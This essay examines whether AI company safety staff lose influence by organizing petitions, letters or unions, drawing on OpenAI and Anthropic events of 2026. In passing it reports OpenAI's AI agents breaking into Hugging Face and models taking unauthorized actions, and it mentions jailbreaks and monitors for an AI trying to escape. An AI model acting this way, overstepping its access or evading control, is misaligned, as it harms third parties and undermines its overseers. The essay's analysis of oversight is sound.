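# Does organized safety pressure cost AI company insiders their influence?

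## Safety staff at AI companies and the ways they press for change

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, seemed to have given in to its researchers while punishing some of them. On September 30 the public learned that its president, Greg Brockman, had dropped a second $25 million gift to a political group that employees had criticized. He had told staff in June that he had no plans to give more (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The same week OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. They say they were fired for being outspoken and for their contact with outside researchers, while the company says it fired them over their handling of sensitive information (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

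Both events bear on a practical question for people inside the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An employee who worries about the dangers of AI can try to persuade managers quietly or join colleagues in pressing them. Collective pressure might achieve more, but it might also lead managers to trust, hire and consult such people less.

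### What safety staff do

Safety staff work to find, measure or reduce the risks of their company's models, and much of this work is testing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff measure how far a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research, and they compare the results with two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework addresses risks of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Test results can change what a company has to do under its own rules. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was its first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards.

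Test results go into written reports. At Anthropic, subject-matter experts draft a Risk Report. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to assess each threat, describe the risk that remains after the company's precautions, and explain whether the models' benefits justify that risk. Other safety staff do alignment research, which tries to make models follow human intentions and values, or advise on whether and how to release a model. Some work with independent evaluators, which test a company's models or examine its safety practices. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research organization, examine its records. Their technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, one of the three employees the company later fired.

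### Where their influence can come from

Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have a formal right to advise on releases but, except for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, no veto. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the reports on a model. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The CEO or a designee then decides. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for them, and OpenAI's framework expressly denies the group any power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. At Anthropic, experts draft and criticize the Risk Report, but the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, make the final determination. They pass it on to the board and to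 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve it.

Even the right to advise depends on documents and teams that management can change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

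Information is another source of influence, perhaps the most useful one for someone who works by private persuasion. An employee who has not seen the test results can object to a release but will struggle to say what is wrong with the safeguards. Under its policy, Anthropic commits to sharing complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones with all staff with ordinary clearance, and it relies on those readers to object if the public version leaves out too much. Any OpenAI employee may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive material.

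Such knowledge does little good unless someone with authority hears it. Certain posts give staff access to executives, and so does custom. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that many of these companies began as research labs that prized openness and collaboration, and their researchers still challenge executives more freely than employees of most large firms would expect.

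Scarce skills give some employees a more concrete kind of leverage. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist writing in early 2025 repeated one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and put pay for standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. Competition for talent during 2025 then drove the largest packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety if they want to keep their best researchers. But the people companies compete for this fiercely are mostly those who make models more capable, so safety researchers can benefit from this leverage only when those colleagues agree with them. *Researchers United?* is very optimistic overall about researchers' power, but it concedes that executives control the enormous budgets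 for training models and that perhaps no single employee can stop a release.

Safety staff's influence depends a good deal on their colleagues' trust. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who had stayed endorsed his concerns. Safety staff can also influence whom the company hires and what newcomers think about the risks. They also need the trust of executives, who can withdraw it. OpenAI defended its October dismissal of three safety researchers by citing the "high degree of trust" that its work requires, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

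### The safety community and effective altruism

Many safety staff come from the safety community, the network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and forums concerned with severe risks from AI. The community includes METR, Redwood Research and many employees of the AI companies. People move between the companies and outside organizations, and stay friends when they do.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, partly overlaps with this network. In its early years it focused largely on global poverty. Some members came to believe that preventing an AI catastrophe would do more good than almost anything else, because such a catastrophe could harm everyone alive and cut off future generations, and because so few people were working on the problem.

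That last point largely explains who holds safety jobs now. For years few universities taught the subject and few firms paid for it, so the people who had studied severe risks from AI had often done so with the community's money and argued about them on its forums. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and gained a board seat as part of the arrangement. The career-advice group 80,000 Hours steered readers toward safety work, including at AI companies. People who think AI might kill millions also have an unusually strong reason to apply for jobs testing it.

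A company that wants experienced safety researchers recruits from a circle whose members know one another, read the same arguments and may have former colleagues at organizations that criticize the company. These connections make hiring easier, but they also give a wary executive reason to question a new employee's loyalty. Many safety staff don't fit this description. Safety teams also employ specialists in computer security, biology and ordinary machine learning who have no tie to the movement, and some people who do have ties reject the label.

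### Forms of pressure, from mildest to strongest

A quiet insider is an employee who pursues safety aims through ordinary work and private persuasion, without joining organized pressure. Organized pressure is a demand on management that employees make together, whether inside the company or in public. Between a word with one's manager and a mass walkout lie several steps:

1. Private memo: One employee sets out a concern to a manager, an executive or a designated recipient. Some companies have formal channels for this. Anthropic promises to accept anonymous reports that it has breached its safety policy, to offer a choice of recipients and to protect reporters from retaliation. The memo is the quiet insider's instrument.
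2. Internal discussion thread: Employees object on the company's chat system, where colleagues and executives can read and answer. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on a set of OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Nobody has to plan a thread, and it becomes organized pressure only when the participants begin to ask for the same thing.
3. Internal petition: Employees put their names to one demand and send it to management without publishing it. Management learns how many people agree, and also who they are. The text may leak, as a 2018 petition by Google employees against work for the Pentagon did.
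4. Signed public letter: The audience now includes journalists, customers and legislators. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk, the subject of Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.
5. Union: Employees form a lasting body to bargain with management, so the pressure does not end when one dispute does. US law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it excludes supervisors, and a demand about when to release a model fits that protection awkwardly. The Brookings commentary suggests gentler relatives, among them a works council, which is a formal body of employees that advises executives, and an employee representative on the board.
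6. Joint resignation: Employees leave together or threaten to. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to go after the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. They were demanding their boss back rather than more caution, so the episode demonstrates the force of a near-unanimous threat but not the likelihood of one over safety.

The order is rough, since a petition from most of a company's researchers can put more pressure on management than a public letter from a dozen of them. In general, though, each step makes the consequences worse for management if it refuses and for the employees if they fail.

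Some well-known events do not count as organized pressure, including the employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which appeared on July 28. It had 1,171 signers at an early count and 1,324 at a later one that Willison recorded. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they made no demand on any employer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also endorsed the aim in a company statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Because it had this support from company leaders, the letter is poor evidence of how they treat letters that oppose them.

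Some insiders resign individually instead of acting as a group. In February 2026, at least four senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, quit publicly within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, posted a two-page letter with footnotes. The four left separately and for varying reasons, and did not make their return conditional on a common demand. By leaving, they also gave up whatever influence they had inside their companies.

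### Employees and outside campaigners

Outsiders also press AI companies, with protests, lawsuits, political spending and open letters of their own. They have no job or internal access to lose, so how a company treats them is at best indirect evidence of what an employee would lose by organizing.

In practice, it can be hard to separate pressure by safety staff from pressure by outside campaigners. Both current and former employees signed the 2024 letter. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's staff together pledged a little over $200,000 to a rival of the political group Brockman had funded. Both groups are super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, and the rival is called the Guardrails Alliance. Stan reports that the Alliance later credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's change of mind, so it is unclear how much the employees achieved by themselves.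 An executive who sees safety staff and outside campaigners as a single movement may also respond to a campaign by trusting the staff less, even if none of them took part.

### The responses that safety staff fear

Employees who advise against organizing worry that management could respond in four ways. Executives could start to see safety advice as a campaign tactic and discount it. Recruiters could reject candidates because they have ties to the safety community or effective altruism, or because they seem likely to organize. Management could give employees only the information their own tasks require, leaving safety staff unable to see the models they have to judge. It could also move critics away from important decisions or dismiss them.

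## State the two arguments so that evidence can test them

Management could respond in any of these four ways even if nobody had organized. A company might restrict information because it fears spies, or cut a safety team to save money. People who advise against organizing therefore have to show that it makes such responses more likely or more severe, and that the influence lost outweighs what the organizers win. Their opponents can accept that companies do all four things but argue that the companies would have done them without any organizing.

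### How organizing could backfire

The warning about hiring circulated in the safety community well before the disputes of 2026. In a forum debate about a union for AI workers, one participant argued that if safety-minded people became known for wanting to slow their companies down, hiring teams would filter them out. *Ten people on the inside* (2025), an essay by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, considers what a handful of worried employees could achieve at a careless company. One commenter on the essay feared that management would decide such people "constantly cause problems for us" and avoid ever hiring them.

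The full argument has four steps:

1. Organizing makes managers see safety staff as a bloc. They may assume that the signers of a petition speak for their friends and teammates too.
2. Managers then expect more leaks and less loyalty from everyone in the bloc.
3. Their response also hits people who never organized. A manager who can't tell who will sign the next letter may restrict a whole team's access, or turn down applicants with ties to the safety community.
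4. Safety staff as a whole lose more influence than the organizers won.

In the third step, people judge an individual by the average of a group because they can't observe the individual well. Economists call this statistical discrimination. If that is how spillover works, it should be worst in hiring, because managers know an applicant mostly from a CV and a few interviews, whereas they know their current staff from months or years of shared work. Spillover also distorts the decision to organize. Other people bear part of the risk, so organizers who consider only their own jobs will underestimate it.

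The first step depends on who signs and what they ask for. Company leaders signed *Pacing the Frontier* alongside their staff, so managers could not easily have treated the signers as a faction. A demand signed only by the safety team and opposed by executives is far more likely to lead to the later steps.

Critics of unions in the forum debates also objected, apart from any concern about backlash, that AI workers as a whole may want to move faster than their bosses do. Many own stock and enjoy working on the newest systems, and some reportedly left Google for companies like OpenAI because they found Google too cautious. A union that represented these workers faithfully might press for speed. Supporters answered that unions have long demanded safer and slower work. But those demands mostly concerned dangers to the workers themselves, so they are weak evidence of what unions would do about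 dangers to everyone else. The objection is serious for a company-wide union, but it hardly applies to a letter from people who already agree with it.

### Why quiet insiders might have little to lose

People who favor organizing start with the largest decisions: whether to train a more capable model, how fast to go, and whether to delay a release when rivals won't. If quiet insiders already fail to sway those decisions, organizing can't reduce their influence over them.

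Anthropic is a natural test case because it employs many safety researchers. In late November, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and plans to pause there and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If this is right, a large safety staff has not changed the company's basic course. But some of those employees may agree with that course, so it doesn't show that they were overruled. CA23 also thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, which is also a kind of influence.

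The reply also depends on the claim that companies shrink their safety work even when nobody provokes them. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and a commenter on Shlegeris's essay complained that the company had "yanked" the promised resources. This case could support the reply, but it could also support the argument about backlash, because the team's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, had taken part in the board's attempt to remove Altman six months before the team was dissolved. A clearer example would be a company that cut its safety work without a campaign, leak or boardroom fight beforehand.

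Finally, scarce skills are supposed to protect people who speak up. Forum advice to job candidates relies on this premise when it encourages them to ask for safety commitments once they hold an offer, because the company has just decided that it wants them and is very unlikely to withdraw the offer over a polite request. An AI company employee reported seeing candidates win concessions this way. But such anecdotes involve one person asking politely and privately before joining, so they are weak evidence of how the same company would treat forty employees with a list of demands.

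This protection is also temporary. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely connected the limited time staff have to act with a vote by Google DeepMind's UK employees to unionize for reasons other than pay. As AI systems take over more research, companies will have less to fear from researchers who leave. Supporters of organizing conclude that staff should use their leverage before it shrinks. But quiet insiders can conclude from the same forecast that, if the most dangerous systems are still to come, it may be wise to protect their access until then. That choice depends on whether access gained through years of discretion will give them any influence when speaking up becomes urgent.

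### The threat to leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained that a dissatisfied member of an organization can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers have more reason to listen to a complaint if they believe the person might otherwise leave. The person loses that bargaining power after leaving.

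Hirschman also saw that easy exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality may leave first, and they would have complained most effectively. Loyalty, in his account, is an attachment that keeps them in place long enough to try voice. A loyal member's threat to leave can be especially effective because everyone knows the member would rather stay.

It is hard for an individual safety researcher to make the threat credible. By quitting, she may lose unvested stock worth millions of dollars, and she might have to leave the country if she is on a work visa. If she promises to quit over a broken safety commitment and then stays, her next promise will be less believable. Her departure alone might also do the company little harm. Striking is risky too, because US law lets a company permanently replace employees who strike over economic demands, although the company must give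 strikers their jobs back if they walked out over its unfair labor practices.

A proposal from the safety community tries to solve this by pooling the threats. Employees would sign identical agreements to resign if their company crossed specified red lines. A third party would hold the names and tell the company only how many had signed. The red lines would have to be serious enough that employees would give up their stock over them, but not so extreme that it would be too late by the time the company crossed them. Management's best response would be to find loopholes in the wording.

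Keeping the names secret would protect the signers from direct reprisals, but it could make spillover onto their colleagues worse. An executive who knows that 80 employees have signed, but not which 80, has a reason to be wary of everyone who might have. Publishing the names reduces the risk to colleagues who didn't sign but increases it for the signers.

Hirschman was also wary of people who never leave. He drew on an account of the Johnson administration during the Vietnam War, in which officials who doubted the war became recognized in-house dissenters. They could state their case and ease their consciences, while their colleagues knew in advance what they would say and discounted it. A quiet insider's views at an AI company could be discounted in the same way, without anyone retaliating. Yet Hirschman saw some value in having doubters still in office when a disastrous crisis came.

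### Bengio's call and the case for staying

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, explicitly asked researchers to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which he addressed to those he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue his research. He argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected both the claim that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China and each company's belief that only it would use the technology morally.

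Bengio wants researchers to leave AI companies for projects such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero. He did not ask researchers to make their departure conditional on anything, so his proposal would not let them bargain by threatening to leave. He has an obvious interest in recruiting them, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it, because a researcher with little influence at a company gives up little by moving. He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and calls these "real reasons to continue".

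The most common fear about leaving is that someone less careful will take over the job. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described former colleagues as torn between that risk and the risk of taking part in enormous harm if they stayed. He chose to join METR, where he hopes to show that independent checks on AI companies are possible. Leaving for an outside evaluator may preserve some access to the companies, and it suits people whose skills the evaluator can use.

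Some of the fullest arguments for working inside AI companies predate Bengio's letter. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was taking a job helping to design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the document that sets out how it should behave. Such work lets a researcher shape the product directly rather than only object to it. In the discussion under his own essay, Shlegeris said he usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff. He made an exception for Anthropic because so many others there would try to put reasonable safety measures in place that one more person adds much less.

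His advice puts organizers in an awkward position. Each member of a small safety staff matters more, but the group has little bargaining power and little political capital to lose. A larger staff could mount a stronger campaign, but managers would have more people to distrust. So evidence from Anthropic may not apply to a company with ten worried researchers, or vice versa.

Leaving can also be a form of voice. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge in public attention to AI risk after Coxon's resignation, although company chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. Others had left AI companies with such warnings before, but the public backing from key staff who remained at Anthropic was new, as *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported. One of them, Evan Hubinger, Benton's former manager, put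 the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Because these employees spoke up and stayed, what happens to their influence is better evidence of what insiders lose by speaking up than anything that happens to Coxon.

### What each side should expect to find

The two arguments lead to different expectations about the record:

| What to check | If organizing causes backlash | If quiet insiders had little to lose |
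|---|---|---|
| Timing | Trust, access and staffing fall after staff organize, and further than at comparable companies where they didn't | They fall at about the same rate either way |
| Who is affected | Quiet colleagues suffer as well as the organizers | Losses fall on the organizers alone, or follow budgets and product plans |
| Hiring | Recruiters become warier of applicants with ties to the safety community | Recruiters keep hiring them because the company needs their skills |
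| Scarce skills | Even employees who are hard to replace lose access | Such employees speak up and keep their posts |
| Large decisions | Insiders won some by private persuasion, then stopped winning them | Insiders were losing them already |
| Results of pressure | Management concedes little, or takes back what it conceded | Organizers win things that private advice had failed to win |

The row on who is affected best distinguishes the two arguments. If a company punishes only the people who signed a letter, they suffer a consequence they could foresee and accept. If it also shuts out a colleague who refused to sign, the organizers have reduced the influence of someone who chose not to take part. The case for organizing would weaken most if an insider were found to have privately persuaded executives to accept a long and expensive delay.

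Timing alone doesn't show that organizing reduced employees' influence. Employees tend to organize when they already distrust management, and the same quarrel that leads them to write a petition may lead executives to cut their access. A company's stated reason doesn't settle the matter either, because managers who wanted to remove an outspoken employee would look for a breach of the rules, but a few breaches will be real.

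### Influence over small matters but not large ones

Both sides could be partly right if insiders win small decisions and lose large ones. Shlegeris's essay describes how that might work. He imagines a company that mostly ignores the risk of AI systems working against human control, but where ten employees worry about it. These employees can put safety measures in place as long as the company finds it easier to let them continue than to fire them. Their measures must therefore use few resources, perhaps 3% of the company's computing power, and must not complicate anyone else's work. He thinks ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially.

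Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in the discussion that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's workflow untouched, although monitoring the company's own use of AI after the fact might come close. He thought the share of computing power was likely to be nearer 0.3%, but agreed that even this could support useful research. The disagreement matters here because insiders have much less to lose if Shah is right than if Shlegeris is.

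A safety measure that is minor for the company can matter a great deal to everyone else. For example, a monitor that catches an AI system trying to escape might cost very little to run. Organizers who risk their influence over such measures for a chance to affect larger decisions may therefore be risking a lot. The comparison has to count how much danger each measure removes, which the amount of trouble it causes the company does not reliably show.

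It also matters how much inside information is worth. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Shlegeris guesses that an insider's private knowledge is worth about as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. He is unusually well connected, so most outsiders are further behind. He thinks the most valuable part is about how companies train models to behave and what goes wrong when they do. He estimates that being a technical employee closes more than half the information gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive. If companies responded to safety pressure by compartmentalizing information, safety staff would lose useful but limited information today. They could lose far more later, because he expects the leading company to become more secretive once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

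Some of that loss would occur without any backlash. When a commenter on *Ten people on the inside* warned that companies might keep worried staff in silos, another replied that information flows poorly by default in any fast-moving organization of more than a thousand people. A safety researcher may fail to get an answer from another team just because the company is busy. Restrictions are evidence of distrust only if they tighten after organizing or fall more heavily on safety staff than on others.

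### Silence without punishment

Fear of backlash can reduce safety staff's influence even if no backlash would come. An employee who expects a petition to ruin her standing may soften a memo or decide not to ask a question. Management then hears fewer objections and never has to decide how to treat the people who make them.

Hopelessness also keeps employees silent. In an interview with *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" at Anthropic, in which people accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work safe. These employees kept quiet because they thought speaking up would change nothing, not because they expected punishment. Stronger protection against retaliation would help employees who are afraid, but those who feel resigned would need to see pressure succeed.

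Fear of retaliation also distorts the evidence, because the people who organize are likely to be those with the least to lose: citizens rather than visa holders, researchers with other offers, employees whose stock has already vested. If managers leave them alone, more vulnerable colleagues can't assume they would be treated the same way. And if nobody at a company has ever suffered for organizing, the company may be tolerant, or its employees may have been too afraid to organize.

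## Estimate how much influence quiet insiders have

Safety staff who organize can lose only the influence they already have. Most people guess how much that is from a few famous resignations or from what friends at the companies tell them. It is better to look at each of a company's decisions and ask what safety staff changed.

### A procedure for estimating influence

1. List the decisions over a set period, perhaps a year, that affected how dangerous the company's models were. Make the list before asking who got their way, and include dull decisions about tests and staffing as well as launches.
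2. Write down what safety staff wanted in each case, using memos or messages from before the decision. People misremember what they asked for once they know what they got. If safety staff disagreed among themselves, record that too.
3. Write down what the company did.
4. Estimate what it would have done without them. Useful clues include what executives already preferred, what the law required, what similar companies with fewer safety staff did, and what changed after an influential person left.
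5. Weigh each difference by how much danger it removed.

The fourth step matters most, because a team can get its way often and still have little influence. Suppose a safety team gets its way in nine decisions out of ten, but executives would have decided eight of those nine the same way without it. That team changed one decision, whereas a team that got its way in only three changed all three if executives would otherwise have decided them differently.

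Outsiders can apply the procedure only roughly, since most of the memos are private. But OpenAI and Anthropic have each made a few decisions that people involved have described in some detail.

### Computing power at OpenAI

The best-documented defeat concerns OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team. We know what the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wanted because they wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The pledge was loosely worded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date", so it would not grow as the company bought more chips, and it included no schedule for its four-year term. OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem of controlling superhuman AI, and expected many teams besides Superalignment to contribute to that work.

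*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the Superalignment team, who said that its quarterly budgets never came close to that share and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Nobody told the team whether to expect 5% a year or almost nothing for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

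Five of Kahn's sources said the team's chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped working at the company. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Both accounts could be true, but the team was only four months old in November, so there is little evidence about how executives would have treated it without the boardroom fight. The sources also said that Sutskever was the only member with enough political capital to win arguments about chips. The team of about 25 depended on his standing with executives and lost most of its influence after the vote damaged that standing.

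Without these researchers, OpenAI would probably have made no such promise and had no such team. They got enough computing power to publish experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, so they had some influence over the budget, but much less than the announcement suggested. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that they wanted to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. Even on their account, in which the company still cared about safety but disagreed with the team about which safety work to fund, the team lost the argument.

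### Teams that OpenAI closed

The Next Web lists two other teams that OpenAI closed after Superalignment. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. The Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026, when its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". By August, Achiam, the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and a former leader of safety teams, Sandhini Agarwal, had all left OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

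These closures differ in importance. The Next Web calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but CNN says it was meant to promote OpenAI's goal that AI benefit all of humanity. Closing it may not have affected anyone who tests models or does alignment research. Two of the three teams also closed around the time their leaders left, which again suggests that influence at OpenAI belonged more to individuals than to teams.

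A team's members may also continue the same work elsewhere in the company. Holmes argued in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (2024) for moving the Superalignment researchers into the main research group, although he thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. Safety researchers who sit with the people building models may hear about decisions earlier. When OpenAI merged safety and research in 2026, the announced aim was to give safety staff a "more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

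The new reporting line makes that harder to believe. Safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who answers to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. In the memo announcing the change, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often. Safety staff who want to slow a release must now persuade the executive in charge of research. To find out whether the merger weakened them, one would have to compare how many people and chips OpenAI devoted to the same safety work before and after.

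Platformer described a similar history at Meta, Google and Twitter. Those companies hired idealistic people to build safeguards and gave their work priority for a while, then gradually cut its funding. Some of the employees spoke out, and the companies eliminated their teams in reorganizations. In this account, the teams lost influence before anyone complained, as people who favor organizing would expect. But it is one journalist's generalization from a few companies, and the reorganizations came after the complaints.

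### Safeguards and the dropped pause at Anthropic

The best-documented success by an insider is at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the company's own policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that without such a policy, Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) for help with chemical or biological weapons.

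He also explains how the policy achieved this. Researchers worked on classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, largely because the policy called for strong protection against jailbreaks. People in many departments then had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints when they blocked harmless requests, and decide which customers to exempt. Many of these people were busy and some doubted the danger, but it helped that the company had publicly declared the goal and its leaders supported it. Later, when someone proposed loosening the protections, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public update.

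Karnofsky is judging his own project, but he also reports its failures. He isn't sure that the jailbreak defenses deserved so much effort, and he worries that the policy drew attention away from basic computer security. His account is good evidence that insiders changed what Anthropic did, but weaker evidence for private persuasion, because much of the policy's force came from being public and an outside organization had helped devise the idea. The policy also had effects beyond Anthropic. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, which then served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

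Until February 2026 the policy also committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. An escape clause let it lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. On February 24 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It kept its existing protections but turned some future requirements, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced the Risk Reports and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

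Safety staff did not all want the same thing. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the rewriting. But in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, so that it could not give in to temptation later. Employees who joined or stayed because they believed this lost something they valued through a change that a fellow insider had argued for.

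Anthropic would probably have dropped the commitment eventually even without Karnofsky, because keeping it could have meant falling behind competitors. He probably had more influence on what replaced it. Dropping the commitment may also have removed less protection than it seems. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and Karnofsky does not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

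But the old rule gave weight to the judgment of the people who assessed the models. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models had not reached the next thresholds, because a different answer could have forced a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Less depends on these assessments under the new policy, so staff can report a high risk more freely, but their report is also less likely to stop anything. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz welcomed the company's honesty but concluded that Anthropic now relies on arguments it considers reasonable rather than on hard barriers to release.

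### Launches and the race

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches during his three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies need the rigor of nuclear power plants. He said OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety practices.

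The public learned a good deal about OpenAI's models from Robinson's reports, but the reports may have described launches without changing them. To show that their writers influenced a launch, we would need a case in which a draft led executives to postpone or alter the product.

The companies slowed down at times in 2026. OpenAI delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models, which Nolan attributed partly to the July letter from employees across the industry. Safety staff may well have recommended these steps in private, but the companies took them amid embarrassing incidents and public criticism, so it is impossible to say how much private advice contributed. The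 pauses were also limited, as OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 is evidence about the company's general course. It is weaker evidence about how managers treat safety advice, because he worked on training models and was not on the safety staff. He gave up his equity to leave, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first". Amodei replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted by the technology blogger paddo, 2026, in *I Agree With Jacob*), and then published a plan to keep building.

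If that reply is accurate, Anthropic's chief executive already accepts much of what a worried employee would tell him, which is an unusual obstacle to private persuasion. He goes ahead because he expects competitors to do so, and his employees can't change what competitors do by talking to him. Employees might still persuade him that a particular safeguard is worth adopting despite its drawbacks.

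Safety staff have visibly changed safeguards and what companies publish. Their private advice has had no comparable success in slowing development. The known slowdowns came with public pressure or after something had gone wrong.

### How quiet influence might work

A theory that the social psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed in 1958 helps to explain why some requests succeed. In his account, members of a group earn "idiosyncrasy credits" by being good at the group's work and following its norms. They use up these credits when they depart from the norms, for example by objecting to something everyone else wants. If they run out, the group stops tolerating them. A safety researcher who has helped to launch several models might therefore get a hearing when she opposes the next one. In Hollander's terms, Sutskever had more credit than anyone else on his team and used all of it when he voted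 to remove Sam Altman.

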